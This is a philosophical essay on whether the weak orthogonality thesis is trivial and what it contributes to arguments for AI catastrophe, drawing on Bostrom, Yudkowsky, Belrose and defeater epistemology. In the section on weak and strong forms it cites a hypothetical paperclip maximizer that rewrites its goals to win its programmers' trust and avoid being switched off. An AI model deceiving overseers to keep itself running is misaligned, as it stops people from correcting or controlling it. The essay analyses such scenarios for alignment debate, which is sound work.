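# Is weak orthogonality trivial, and what does it contribute to arguments for AI catastrophe?

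## What the weak orthogonality premise says and what a defeater is

The orthogonality thesis is, roughly, the claim that a very intelligent agent could have almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and it has since become a common premise in catastrophe arguments, which are arguments that advanced AI is likely enough to disempower or destroy humanity to warrant serious concern. The philosophers Müller and Cannon find only two premises in the standard argument of this kind. The first is that AI may reach superintelligent levels, at which point humans lose control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis.

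Weak orthogonality, the weakest version of the orthogonality thesis, is the claim that an agent could have both high intelligence and non-benevolent final goals. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and "non-benevolent" covers indifference to people as well as malice. The claim is very hard to dispute, and most people accept it on first hearing. Critics call it too trivial to support any conclusion about risk. Defenders reply that it removes the presumption of benevolence, which is the assumption, made without argument, that a sufficiently intelligent machine will have good goals.

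The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a reply of this sort in *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference page on the AI Alignment Forum. He sets the thesis against views he calls "inevitablist", such as the view that a machine built to make paperclips would reflect on that goal, find it stupid and come to value all sapient life instead. He thinks the thesis matters because two further propositions depend on it. The first is that people can build a nice AI, and the second is that they can also fail, in which case the AI will not decide to be nice of its own accord. The thesis therefore applies equally to good and bad machines.

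### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes along which possible agents can vary freely. His thesis is that "more or less any" level of intelligence could in principle go with "more or less any" final goal. His examples are AIs whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, calculate decimal places of pi forever, or maximize the number of paperclips in their future.

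Bostrom uses "intelligence" in an instrumental sense, to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, whatever the ends are. He distinguishes it from "rationality", which some philosophers use for something richer. Derek Parfit, for instance, imagined a man who cares about all his future pleasures and pains except those that fall on a future Tuesday, and Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that. Even if the preference is irrational, the man could still plan superbly and so be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

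Bostrom treats moral knowledge the same way. Even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, an agent might predict and plan flawlessly but lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them. He uses the thin sense of "intelligence" because he wants to know what different kinds of systems would do, and a system that fails some test of full rationality could still have great power over the world. Yudkowsky adds that a paperclip maximizer able to build Dyson spheres (structures that enclose a star to capture its energy) would be just as powerful if we defined "intelligent" narrowly enough to exclude it.

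Bostrom also connects the thesis with David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, no amount of learning would by itself give a machine good motives. The thesis would still hold if Hume was wrong, provided that a strong standing desire can override any motivation beliefs produce, or that an agent can be highly intelligent without acquiring the motivating beliefs. Bostrom mentions a third possibility, a system built so differently from a human mind that it has nothing much like beliefs or desires.

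The phrase "more or less" covers a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for a very complex goal. A system may only count as having a goal if it integrates the goal into its decision-making, which takes processing power. And a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. None of these exceptions applies to the case that matters for risk, a highly intelligent agent with a simple goal that doesn't take people into account. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, read the wording as indicating what one should typically expect to be possible, not as an infallible principle.

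A footnote in Bostrom's paper limits the thesis further. The thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and final goal are logically possible. It does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent some chosen goal would be practically easy, even for someone who already knew how to build the intelligence. Yet a few pages earlier, Bostrom remarks that an AI with a simple goal such as counting sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values. This engineering claim may well be right, but it does not follow from the thesis, so it is an extra premise in any catastrophe argument that uses it.

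### Four claims under one name

Writers have used the word "orthogonality" for claims of very different strength. Four of them need separate names.

| Claim | Content | With paperclips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak orthogonality | High intelligence and a non-benevolent final goal can occur together in one possible agent | A brilliant agent that wants only paperclips is possible |
| Bostrom's thesis | Nearly any level of intelligence can occur with nearly any final goal | So is one that wants only staples, or only sand counts, at nearly any level of brilliance |
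| Strong orthogonality | An agent with a given goal is no harder to make than the goal itself is to achieve | If a brilliant mind could work out how to make paperclips for pay, a mind that simply wants them poses no extra difficulty |
| Statistical independence | Learning how intelligent an agent is gives no information about its goals | News that a machine is brilliant leaves the odds that it wants paperclips where they were |

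Yudkowsky explains his strong orthogonality claim with a story in which aliens credibly offer people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special intellectual trouble estimating how many paperclips a plan would produce, searching for better plans, and remembering to eat in the meantime. Yudkowsky claims that an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at getting them as people, or superintelligent versions of people, would be under the aliens' offer, and that it needs no twist or blind spot in its thinking. The claim would be false if, for example, a paperclip maximizer could keep wanting paperclips only because a defect kept it from noticing how pointless they are, and that defect also limited its intelligence.

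Nobody could work out how to make a cryptographic hash of the state of the universe equal zero as often as possible, whatever the pay, so strong orthogonality does not imply that a capable agent could have that goal. Nor does it hold for every agent design. AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent, can care only about functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, and a designer could not easily rework it to care about making diamonds. But Yudkowsky would count it against the thesis if an agent had special trouble preserving any goal other than kindness over time. He reports, cautioning that he may be misquoting, that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives significant probability to a failure in roughly this area, where perhaps only some goals can stay stable when a powerful AI reflects on itself. Strong orthogonality would then be false, which would be bad news because human-friendly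 goals might not be among the stable ones.

Yudkowsky also has a weak form. He argues that because making paperclips is a tractable goal, some agent in the space of possible designs pursues it. Applied to one goal after another, this comes close to Bostrom's thesis. Weak orthogonality as defined in the table is a weaker claim, since it needs only one non-benevolent example. Miller and colleagues instead distinguish "weak" from "strong" by environment. Their strong version is that in any given environment nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is compatible, and their weak version is that for nearly every pairing there is some environment in which it is compatible. They describe a paperclip maximizer that rewrites its own goals to give weight to its programmers' wishes, so that they will trust it and leave it switched on. They present this as a counterexample only to their strong version,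 and it does not count against weak orthogonality.

Bostrom's thesis entails weak orthogonality, since non-benevolent goals fill a large part of the graph and his exceptions remove only small, unusual parts of it. Weak orthogonality does not entail Bostrom's thesis. Another of the inevitablist views on Yudkowsky's page is that every superintelligence, whatever its makers intended, would end up pursuing only its own survival. If that view were correct, weak orthogonality would be true but Bostrom's thesis would be false.

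Strong orthogonality also entails weak orthogonality, because paperclips are a tractable goal. It entails most of Bostrom's thesis too, the part that covers goals an intelligent agent could make progress on. But Bostrom's thesis does not entail strong orthogonality. A paperclip maximizer might be possible at every level of intelligence and still need ten times the computing power of a benevolent machine, because of the extra machinery that stops it from reconsidering its goal. The footnote about practical ease allows for this possibility.

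Statistical independence is a different kind of claim from the other three, rather than a stronger one. The others concern possible designs, while independence concerns a population of agents, or somebody's expectations about one. Strong orthogonality does not entail independence. Yudkowsky says explicitly that his thesis has no bearing on whether a researcher would want to build a paperclip maximizer. If only careful laboratories could build the most intelligent machines, and they built kind ones, intelligence would be good evidence of kindness even though an unkind machine would have been just as easy to make. Independence does not entail strong orthogonality either, since paperclip maximizers could be hard to make and equally rare at all levels of intelligence.

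Strictly, independence does not even entail weak orthogonality. If every agent had to be kind, we would learn nothing about an agent's kindness from its intelligence, because we would already know it was kind. Independence would hold, but weak orthogonality would be false. The entailment holds if we also assume that some agents are not kind and some are highly intelligent. For example, if one machine in a hundred wants only paperclips, and goals are independent of intelligence, then one in a hundred of the most intelligent machines wants only paperclips. Independence does not determine whether that share is one in a hundred or nearly all.

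People do confuse these claims. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two small polls on what the thesis implies. In one, 14 of 16 respondents chose the option that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. The post acknowledges that some respondents may have read "no relationship" as "no strict logical implication", and that an early comment probably swayed the second poll. With samples this small, the polls mostly show how much the answers depend on the wording.

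Recent papers still interpret the thesis differently. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) takes it to be that an arbitrarily intelligent system can have arbitrary final goals without contradiction, which is close to Bostrom's own statement. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes it to be that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, including human welfare. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) reads it as an "absolute separation" of intelligence from values and objects that evolved intelligence is inherently value-laden, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That objection has some force against a claim of statistical independence but much less against a claim about what is possible, because how evolution produced minds does not settle which other minds there could be.

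### Undercutting and rebutting defeaters

Defenders of weak orthogonality reply that it removes an assumption. Epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, has a vocabulary for this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, Roderick Chisholm held that when something looks red to a person, the person may reasonably presume that it is red, but later information can overturn that presumption.

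John Pollock turned the idea into a theory. In Pollock (1994), *Justification and Defeat*, a prima facie reason is one that creates a presumption in favour of a conclusion without proving it, and a defeater is a consideration that defeats such a reason. Pollock distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to deny the conclusion, from undercutting defeaters, which attack the connection between the reason and the conclusion without giving any reason to think the conclusion false. In his example of undercutting, an observer sees an object that looks red, then learns that it sits under red lights, which can make things look red when they are not. The observer should stop inferring that the object is red, but has not learned that it is some other colour, since red things also look red under red lights. If someone trustworthy had said "I painted it white this morning", that would have been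 a rebutting defeater.

Baker-Hytch and Benton, in *Defeatism Defeated*, put the usual picture into probabilities before they criticise it. Let p be "the object is red" and q be "the object looks red". At first q raises the probability of p:

Pr(p | q) > Pr(p)

An undercutting defeater d cancels that support, and the probability falls back to roughly where it stood before q came in:

Pr(p | q and d) ≈ Pr(p)

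A rebutting defeater goes further and makes p likely to be false.

Let p be "this machine is benevolent" and q be "this machine is highly intelligent". Suppose a person thinks the machine is 40% likely to be benevolent before learning that it is highly intelligent, and 95% likely afterwards, because of the presumption of benevolence. A complete undercutting defeater returns the person to 40%, not to 5%. Someone who started at 90% because they trusted the builders would return to 90%.

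Baker-Hytch and Benton think this picture of defeat is badly flawed as an account of how people lose knowledge. If a person's evidence already includes the fact that the object is red, news about the lights cannot lower the probability that it is red. If the evidence includes only the fact that it looks red, then it never favoured "it is red" over "it looks red but is not", and it is hard to see how the person ever knew the colour. The objection probably matters little here, because the presumption of benevolence was never knowledge and the arithmetic needs only a degree of confidence that rises and then falls.

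A more serious difficulty is that Pollock's observer learns that *this* object is under red lights, whereas weak orthogonality says, on its face, only that some possible agent is both brilliant and non-benevolent. Somebody who knew only that red lights exist somewhere would have no reason to distrust their eyes, because a prima facie reason already allows for exceptions. One possible exception is enough to refute the claim that intelligence guarantees benevolence, but it is not obviously enough against the looser claim that intelligent agents usually turn out benevolent. Undercutting that looser claim completely would require something closer to statistical independence, which weak orthogonality does not entail.

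The weak premise may count against the looser claim in another way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* adds a third kind of defeater, the "no-reason" defeater, to Pollock's two. For example, Johnny believes that he will turn into a zombie when he dies. On reflection he cannot find any reason for believing this, and he sees that it is the sort of belief one ought to have a reason for. He should give it up, even though nobody has offered him evidence against it. Someone who trusted a machine because intelligence seemed to guarantee goodness, and who then stops believing in that guarantee, is in much the same position unless they have other grounds for expecting benevolence.

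Undercutting can also restore a conclusion, as in an example from Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning*. Someone sees many swans, all of them white, and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, says that not all swans are white, which rebuts the conclusion. Then Simon, whom the person regards as very reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark undercuts Herbert's testimony without giving any evidence about the colour of swans. The original conclusion then stands again, but only because the earlier observations of swans support it.

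A catastrophe argument could have the same structure. Some positive case for danger would correspond to the observed swans, the presumption of benevolence to Herbert, and weak orthogonality to Simon.

### The removal test

A premise is idle if removing it leaves the support for the conclusion unchanged. We can test this by writing out the argument step by step, deleting the premise, and checking which steps, if any, fail. If none fail, the premise is idle. The same test applies to every published argument discussed below.

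Deleting a premise means continuing the argument without it, not assuming that it is false. Assuming that it is false would make nearly any premise look important. A reply to an objection also counts as a step in the argument. If we delete Simon's remark, the inference from white swans to all swans looks untouched, but Herbert's testimony is now unanswered, so the conclusion is no longer justified. Anyone who checked only the premises that directly support the conclusion would have wrongly judged Simon's remark unnecessary.

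The wording of the premise also needs care, because published arguments seldom use the weak version. In Müller and Cannon's standard argument, any level of intelligence can go with any goal. *AGI Ruin*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute of the case for danger, says that intelligence can in principle be directed toward any "compact" goal. Stuart Armstrong, who wrote the longest early defence of the thesis, restricted it to agents of high intelligence. So before deleting the premise, it makes sense to replace it with weak orthogonality. If the argument then fails, it was relying on one of the stronger claims, not on weak orthogonality alone.

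## The charge that the premise is trivial, false or unintelligible

In *Deconstructing Bostrom's Classic Argument for AI Doom* (2024), the machine learning researcher Nora Belrose shared a video in which she and Lance Bush, a social psychologist and philosopher, discuss the orthogonality thesis. She holds that the thesis is trivial if it means only that a brilliant agent with bad goals is possible, false if it is a claim about how likely different pairings of intelligence and goals are, and unintelligible if it is neither.

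In the comments under her post, Belrose accuses Bostrom of treating what is possible as probable in his book *Superintelligence*. She adds that without this fallacy he would have had little need to bring up the thesis, "because it's such a weak claim". This is a much stronger charge than triviality, because it implies that a sound argument for catastrophe could omit the thesis without being weakened.

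Four claims go under the name "orthogonality". The word "trivial" fits weak orthogonality best, while critics mainly call statistical independence false. Strong orthogonality is about how hard an agent is to make, not whether one is possible or probable. Belrose calls this claim "pretty obviously false" too, partly because developers will find it harder to instil goals for which training data is scarce.

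### Earlier versions of the charge

Anton Geraschenko made a similar complaint in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal* (2016), posted on Arbital, the website that first hosted Yudkowsky's reference page. He worried that people defend a true but useless version of the thesis, then rely on a useful but implausible one, and may not notice the switch.

Geraschenko asked which kinds of arbitrarily powerful agent could exist. His candidates included an agent that maximizes paperclips, one that maximizes phlogiston (a nonexistent substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed in), and one that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Defenders of the thesis had told him that such circular preferences fall outside the space of goals. He thought it very likely that other goals would be excluded too, once an agent understood enough. The thesis is probably false if "any goal" means any goal that our current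 understanding of intelligence doesn't exclude. If it means any goal that a powerful agent can have, the thesis is a tautology and distracts people from finding out which goals those are.

Yudkowsky replied that circular preferences don't matter, because every argument he knew of that depends on orthogonality still works for agents with non-circular preferences. A friendly agent and a paperclip maximizer should both still be possible. He conceded that the argument from the number of possible minds, which might seem to support circular preferences too, could be too crude to do more than prompt an intuition.

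Geraschenko answered that there are infinitely many integers, but none has two different prime factorizations, and it would be absurd to insist that one must "because there are so many integers". He suspected that there could be similar theorems about minds, showing that enough cognitive power restricts an agent's goals. Yudkowsky conceded that the argument from the number of possible minds would prove too much if taken as the whole case, but he still thought it gave some support to the conclusion. "All AIs have property P" has many chances to be wrong, he wrote, while "At least one AI has property P" has many chances to be right.

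The analogy is a good objection to arguing from numbers alone, but it threatens Bostrom's thesis much more than weak orthogonality. A theorem that excluded a large class of goals would refute the claim that nearly any goal is possible, but it would refute weak orthogonality only if it excluded every goal that isn't benevolent. The charge of tautology also fails against weak orthogonality. It is a tautology that powerful agents can have whatever goals powerful agents can have, but someone could coherently deny that some of those goals are non-benevolent. Geraschenko's remaining complaint, that the arguments for the thesis don't show it to be true of "agents we ought to care about", is harder to answer, because a bare claim of possibility doesn't specify which agents those are.

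Sasha Cooper's *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, which appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2022, uses the image of a motte-and-bailey castle. The motte is a fortified mound that is easy to defend, and the bailey is the more useful land around it, which is not. Someone who argues in this way makes a bold claim, retreats to a safe one when challenged, and returns to the bold one afterwards. Cooper finds one motte and two baileys in discussions of orthogonality:

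- The motte is that almost any set of motivations could in theory go with high intelligence, so AI will not necessarily be friendly.
- The inner bailey is that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI, so caution is wise.
- The outer bailey is that intelligence and motivation have almost no relationship. Since only a tiny share of possible motivations is compatible with human existence, friendly AI is then extremely unlikely.

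Cooper considers the inner bailey plausible, but thinks it is an empirical claim on which arguments about theoretical possibility have "virtually no bearing". Cooper blames Bostrom's and Armstrong's wording, but does not accuse them of intending to mislead anyone. Many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", and Armstrong wrote that high intelligence provides "extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals. Cooper thinks a reader could easily take this to mean that all goals are about equally likely. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that anyone who reads it that way doesn't know what "constraint" means.

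### How far people confuse possibility with probability

Cooper's evidence for the confusion includes the two small, differently worded polls, in which 88% of respondents chose something like independence in the first and at most 23% did in the second. Chance alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap, even with so few respondents. The wording, the options or an early comment on the second poll probably caused it, and polling more people would not have removed those influences. Cooper's best guess is that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists familiar with the thesis interpret it as independence.

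The polls are also hard to use as evidence of a fallacy because respondents had to say what the thesis implies, and someone can think it implies independence and reject it for that reason. Byrnes, commenting on *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, also pointed out that neither poll mentioned that people will be trying to build aligned AI, which he thinks is the main reason well-informed optimists are optimistic. A respondent might see no link between intelligence and goals in the abstract and still expect the machines people actually build to be friendly.

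Cooper later added three published examples that are somewhat better evidence. A paper by David Denkenberger and colleagues on food supplies after global catastrophes describes the goals of an artificial intelligence as "essentially arbitrary" and cites Bostrom. The philosopher William MacAskill, describing the scenario associated with *Superintelligence*, writes that the AI's aims would "almost certainly" differ from humanity's. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asks why anyone should expect to hit a tiny target in an enormous space without a specific reason to think so. The first two sound like claims about probability. Miles is instead asking the optimist for a reason, which can be a fair request even if the thesis implies nothing about probability.

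Commenters disagreed about how common the mistake is. One wrote that until reading the post they had thought the orthogonality thesis was the main reason researchers worry about AI. Byrnes could not recall seeing that view even as a rare opinion. The popular authors he listed all rely on something else as well or instead, such as arms races between developers or the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people want once a system optimizes for it. These are only impressions, and both could be right, since researchers may rarely infer danger from the thesis alone while newcomers do so fairly often.

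### Is the probability reading false?

A claim about probability has to specify a population of agents, and the orthogonality thesis doesn't specify one. Byrnes, again in the comments on *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, describes one candidate, which is the set of programs that pass some test of intelligence out of all 2^8,000,000 possible one-megabyte programs. He accepts something like statistical independence for a population of this kind. But human programmers don't choose programs at random, and Byrnes gives a much lower probability to the claim that an AI they make will have a goal picked uniformly at random, even though he is pessimistic about how advanced AI will turn out.

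Cooper doubted that merely possible programs can have statistics. Most people would agree that age and death are statistically related, and they would not change their minds on hearing how many possible old people there are. Belrose makes a related demand of arguments that count possible goals, which is that anyone who uses a uniform prior, giving every option the same probability, must explain the mechanism that makes this reasonable in the case at hand. This suggests one reading of "unintelligible" in her charge, namely that "intelligence and goals are independent" has no definite meaning until somebody says which agents it is about and how they come to exist.

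Strict independence is very likely false for the machines that people will actually build. Builders have preferences about what their machines do, and their methods make some goals easier to produce than others. Cooper lists nine ways in which a strong link between intelligence and motivation could arise. In one, friendly AI is about as easy to build as any other kind, and most developers build it because they want it. In another, a machine cannot model social behaviour well without acquiring some genuine sense of social responsibility.

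But the fact that independence is false is not reassuring in itself, because the relationship between intelligence and goals could make harmful goals either more or less likely. Cooper notes that Bostrom asserts a fairly strong and unwelcome relationship when he remarks that simple goals, such as making paperclips, would be easier to give an AI. Someone who rejects independence still has to find out which goals become more likely and by how much.

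### Four meanings of "trivial"

"Trivial" can express at least four complaints about a premise: that it is true by definition, that it is obvious, that all parties to the dispute accept it, or that it adds nothing to the argument.

Suppose some people are about to eat wild mushrooms. A guest warns that the mushrooms come from a wood where death caps, which can kill, are common. The cook answers that they taste delicious, so they must be safe. The guest replies that a mushroom can taste good and still be poisonous.

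The guest's reply is obvious to nearly everyone, but it is not true by definition, since the meaning of "delicious" does not determine what a mushroom does to the liver. Not everyone at the table accepts it either, because the cook has just reasoned as if it were false. The reply also matters to the argument. Without it, the cook's answer would have gone unchallenged, and the warning about the wood would no longer have been persuasive.

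Suppose an expert examines the mushrooms and says they are death caps. The guest's reply is as obvious as before, and the cook may still dispute it, but it is now idle, because the danger follows from the species without any general principle about taste. So whether a premise is idle depends on the rest of the argument.

A premise can also be true by definition without being obvious or useless. If a field guide says that fifty grams can kill, and the cook has put two ounces on each plate, the warning relies on two ounces being more than fifty grams. This is true by the definition of an ounce, but someone who has only used grams may not know it.

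On its own, the guest's reply gives nobody a reason to fear the mushrooms. It would be equally true of supermarket mushrooms, and no one would stop eating those because of it. The reason for concern is that death caps grow in the wood, and the reply only stops the cook from dismissing that reason.

### Does the premise follow from the definitions?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, replied to Belrose that he would choose "trivial" from her three options, but would rather call the thesis extremely obvious to him, because some people disagree with it. He thought its proponents intend it to be obvious. He agreed that people cite it in support of claims it doesn't imply, such as the claim that misalignment is likely, and that this produces a motte-and-bailey in practice, but he didn't think this made the thesis wrong. He could not recall Bostrom or Yudkowsky moving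 from the thesis to such claims without further argument, although he would not have been very surprised to find a case, particularly in Bostrom.

Belrose answered that the definitions of "intelligence" and "goal" that make the thesis trivially true are "bad, unhelpful definitions". She thinks the thesis is false, and that even if it were true, it would be trivial. These two verdicts are consistent if the thesis is trivially true under the definitions she rejects and false under better ones.

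Bostrom's definition of intelligence, as skill at finding means to whatever ends an agent has, makes the thesis easier to accept because it lets us call an agent intelligent without knowing its ends. But a definition that leaves a question open doesn't guarantee that every answer is possible. In Geraschenko's example, the definition of an integer doesn't specify how many prime factorizations it has, yet no integer can have two different ones.

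Cooper distinguishes two versions of the motte in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*. The first is that we know of no mathematical proof or physical law that forces a very strong relationship between intelligence and motivation. The second is that no such law exists. Cooper regards the first as too trivial to need an argument, but the second could be false. The law that relates mass to gravity would also have looked wildly improbable if someone had guessed it long before its discovery. A catastrophe argument needs something closer to the second version, because a machine can only cause harm if the laws of nature allow it to exist. So the form of weak orthogonality that matters for risk is very plausible, but it is not true by definition.

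Defining intelligence to include good judgement about goals would not solve the problem, since a paperclip maximizer that no longer counted as intelligent would be as powerful as before. It would help to show that nothing can become very good at planning without also acquiring good judgement about goals. But that is a substantive claim about minds, so weak orthogonality, which denies it, is substantive too.

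### Is it obvious, and does everyone accept it?

Greenblatt and Belrose largely agree that the bare possibility claim is obvious if one grants Bostrom's definitions. They disagree sharply about strong orthogonality, which he called pretty obvious and she called pretty obviously false, partly because they had different claims in mind. Greenblatt then accepted that current methods can make it hard to get an AI to pursue certain goals, especially goals that are hard to specify with the available data. He took the strong thesis to be about whether an AI tries to pursue a goal at all, which he thought was somewhat separate from how competently it does so.

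Some people doubt even the weaker versions. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* puts the probability of the thesis near 50%. It argues that if there are objective moral truths, a superintelligent and fully rational agent would discover what is worth pursuing and start pursuing it, even if it had begun by wanting paperclips. Some professional philosophers have related doubts.

Commenters on *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* disagreed about whether anyone needed to be told the premise. Yudkowsky had once given the economist Bryan Caplan a short argument that AI is dangerous, which began with the orthogonality thesis and drew from it the point that AIs are "not automatically nice". One commenter objected that Caplan is a sane person who would never have thought it logically impossible for an AI to be misaligned, so there was no reason to present this to him as an important argument.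 Another replied that many people expect AI to be benevolent by default, or assume that we could reason with it or easily shut it down if it were not.

Both commenters could be right. People often grant a possibility when somebody states it and ignore it the rest of the time. The cook might agree that some poisonous mushrooms taste good, and still serve these ones because they taste good. In that case everybody accepts the premise, but it is still worth stating. Neither commenter offered more than an impression of how many people reason this way about AI, which is an empirical question.

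### Does it follow that the premise is idle?

Belrose infers that there would be little need to mention the claim because it is so weak. This doesn't follow in general. In the mushroom example, the guest's reply is weak and obvious, but the guest still needs it. Belrose may be right that a particular argument doesn't need the claim, but showing this requires examining the details of that argument.

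Another comment on *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* borrows an example from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. It argues that people could in principle give cars any goals, but that this has almost no bearing on what goals cars will have. This seems correct as a point about probability. But nobody believes that a car gets kinder as its engine gets more powerful, so with cars there is no presumption of benevolence to remove. If many people did believe this, and objected to seat belts for that reason, it would be useful to point out that a powerful car can run people over.

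Cooper concludes that the thesis, properly understood, is so weak that it has "almost no practical relevance", but also allows that the arguments for it may help to dislodge complacency about intelligent agents "obviously" being moral. If this complacency is common among people who build or regulate AI, dislodging it would have considerable practical relevance, so the two statements are hard to reconcile. They are consistent if hardly anyone is complacent in this way, or if people's confidence rests on something other than intelligence, such as trust in the developers, which weak orthogonality does not undermine.

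Critics are therefore right that the weak premise is obvious, at least to people who accept Bostrom's definitions, and the charge is a good reason to reject any argument that treats the premise as evidence that bad goals are likely. It does not show that the premise is idle. To show that, a critic would have to apply the removal test to a specific argument for catastrophe.

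## Arguments that inferred a machine's motives from its intelligence

Weak orthogonality can only remove the presumption of benevolence from an argument that contains it, so it matters whether anyone has argued that way. Yudkowsky did in the late 1990s, when he wanted to build superintelligence as fast as possible, partly because he expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out what is right and do it. In his 2025 book with Nate Soares, he instead warned that superintelligence would kill everyone.

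### Yudkowsky's case for building superintelligence quickly

In November 1996, Yudkowsky announced an "Interim Meaning of Life" in an online message (*Sites*, 1996). It was to reach the Singularity, the point at which technology produces minds smarter than human ones, as soon as possible. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999), he added that humanity's role in the cosmos is to become or create its successors. He also proposed an institution to bring about the Singularity in *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), and the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, followed in July 2000.

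In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, an autobiographical post from 2008, Yudkowsky recalls somebody asking him how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral. He took the question for mere denial. He had used his intelligence to work out his own ethics, and nobody can teach a chimpanzee the Prisoner's Dilemma, a puzzle about when self-interested people should cooperate. He concluded that superintelligence "would necessarily imply supermorality". But his examples only show that sophisticated moral reasoning requires intelligence, and an intelligent agent may still be immoral, since running a large fraud requires intelligence too.

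In 1997 he tried to turn this intuition into an inescapable argument. Yudkowsky, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, restates it in a paragraph that comes to roughly the following steps:

1. Either life has a meaning, so that some outcomes are better than others, or all outcomes have zero value.
2. If all outcomes have zero value, no choice is better than any other, so this possibility makes no difference to what we should do.
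3. We should therefore act as if life has a meaning, even though we don't know what it is.
4. People are still arguing about what it is, so the problem is probably too hard for them.
5. A superintelligence could solve it.
6. A superintelligence that found the meaning of life would act on it.
7. So we should build a superintelligence.

Step 6 is the one that weak orthogonality blocks. Yudkowsky left it unstated in 1997, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

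Yudkowsky gave a separate reason for hurrying in *Re: purpose of AIs*, a message of December 1999. He admitted that nobody knew what would happen after smarter machines arrived, but he thought it was probably better than leaving human minds in charge until they blew themselves up, for instance in a nanotechnology war. This argument compares two gambles and requires a much weaker claim than step 6.

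Yudkowsky wrote the 2008 version from memory and warns that he doesn't trust his reconstruction, but a document from the time supports part of it. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) gives "moderate probability" to the possibility that a superintelligence would find all goals worthless and stop acting. He doesn't worry about this possibility because it cancels out when he decides where to direct his efforts.

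### What step 6 contributes

The cancelling in steps 2 and 3 is sound if we grant step 1. Let p be the probability that life has a meaning, and let V(build) and V(wait) be the values of building a superintelligence and of waiting, if it does. The difference in expected value between the two choices is

[p × V(build) + (1 − p) × 0] − [p × V(wait) + (1 − p) × 0] = p × [V(build) − V(wait)]

As long as p is above zero, its size doesn't affect which choice is better. Yudkowsky later noticed that any value shared by all outcomes would cancel, not only zero. If all outcomes were equally meaningful and each had a value of 100, the 100s would cancel too.

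So the choice depends on whether building is better than waiting if life does have a meaning. Suppose a superintelligence that acts on the meaning of life is worth 100, one that pursues something else is worth 0, and waiting is worth 20. Let q be the probability that the superintelligence acts on the meaning of life. Building is worth 100q, so it is better than waiting whenever q is above 0.2, and step 6 puts q at 1.

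If a brilliant agent could want only paperclips, q need not be 1, because a machine might discover the meaning of life and carry on making paperclips. The same possibility answers Yudkowsky's 1997 reply to people who feared extinction. He said that anyone who predicts that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity must think either that this would be right or that nothing is right. He left out the possibility that the machine would do it even though it was wrong. The objectors need weak orthogonality to answer this dilemma, so the premise mattered in that dispute.

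But the premise doesn't supply a new value for q. Someone who lowered q from 1 to 0.95, or even to 0.3, would still build the machine. The 1997 argument was supposed to be a proof, so one possible exception is enough to defeat it. The policy of building quickly could survive that exception, and arguing against the policy would require evidence about how likely bad goals are.

By 1998 Yudkowsky had conceded that there might be exceptions. *Singularity Analysis* includes a scenario in which superintelligences end up with essentially arbitrary goals, which he rated "very slightly plausible". He gave an 85% chance that at some level of intelligence rational goals become certain to win out over arbitrary ones, at least in AIs that humans could design. He thought rational goals were nearly certain to win even if there was no such level.

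Yudkowsky's reason in 1998 was that he thought moral questions are questions of truth, and that truths are more stable than falsehoods in a mind that keeps getting smarter and rewriting itself. Goals with a deep justification would support one another through each revision, while an arbitrary goal that dropped out once would never return. Because he had this argument, he did not strictly hold the presumption of benevolence, which is by definition an assumption made without argument. Telling him that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible would have added little to what he already granted. An objector would have had to answer the argument from stability, perhaps by pointing out that a machine needs some standard for choosing between goals. If it judges every revision by how many paperclips will result, it has no reason to prefer goals with a deeper justification.

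Yudkowsky also wasn't confident that the machine would be kind to people. In the same document, he admits that he used to say superintelligences would be ethical without having any idea what "ethical" meant, and that the ultimate good might involve using humanity for spare atoms. In *Dreams of Transcendence*, Yudkowsky (1999) says that he wants to serve the ultimate good and hopes it will include endless growth for every human being. He could therefore have accepted weak orthogonality as worded, since it counts indifference to people as non-benevolent. But his argument was incompatible with an intelligent agent whose goals are wrong by the true standard, whatever that standard is. Paperclip maximizers are normally supposed to be both indifferent to people and wrong by that standard, so the example counts against his argument whether "non-benevolent" means indifferent or wrong.

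### How Yudkowsky gave the view up

By 2001 Yudkowsky had come to treat benevolence as a design problem. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001) describes the features an AI would need to be benevolent, and leaves open whether a mind built without them would help or harm the world. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky recalls that he still recommended such features only as a precaution. He didn't think he knew whether a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into paperclips.

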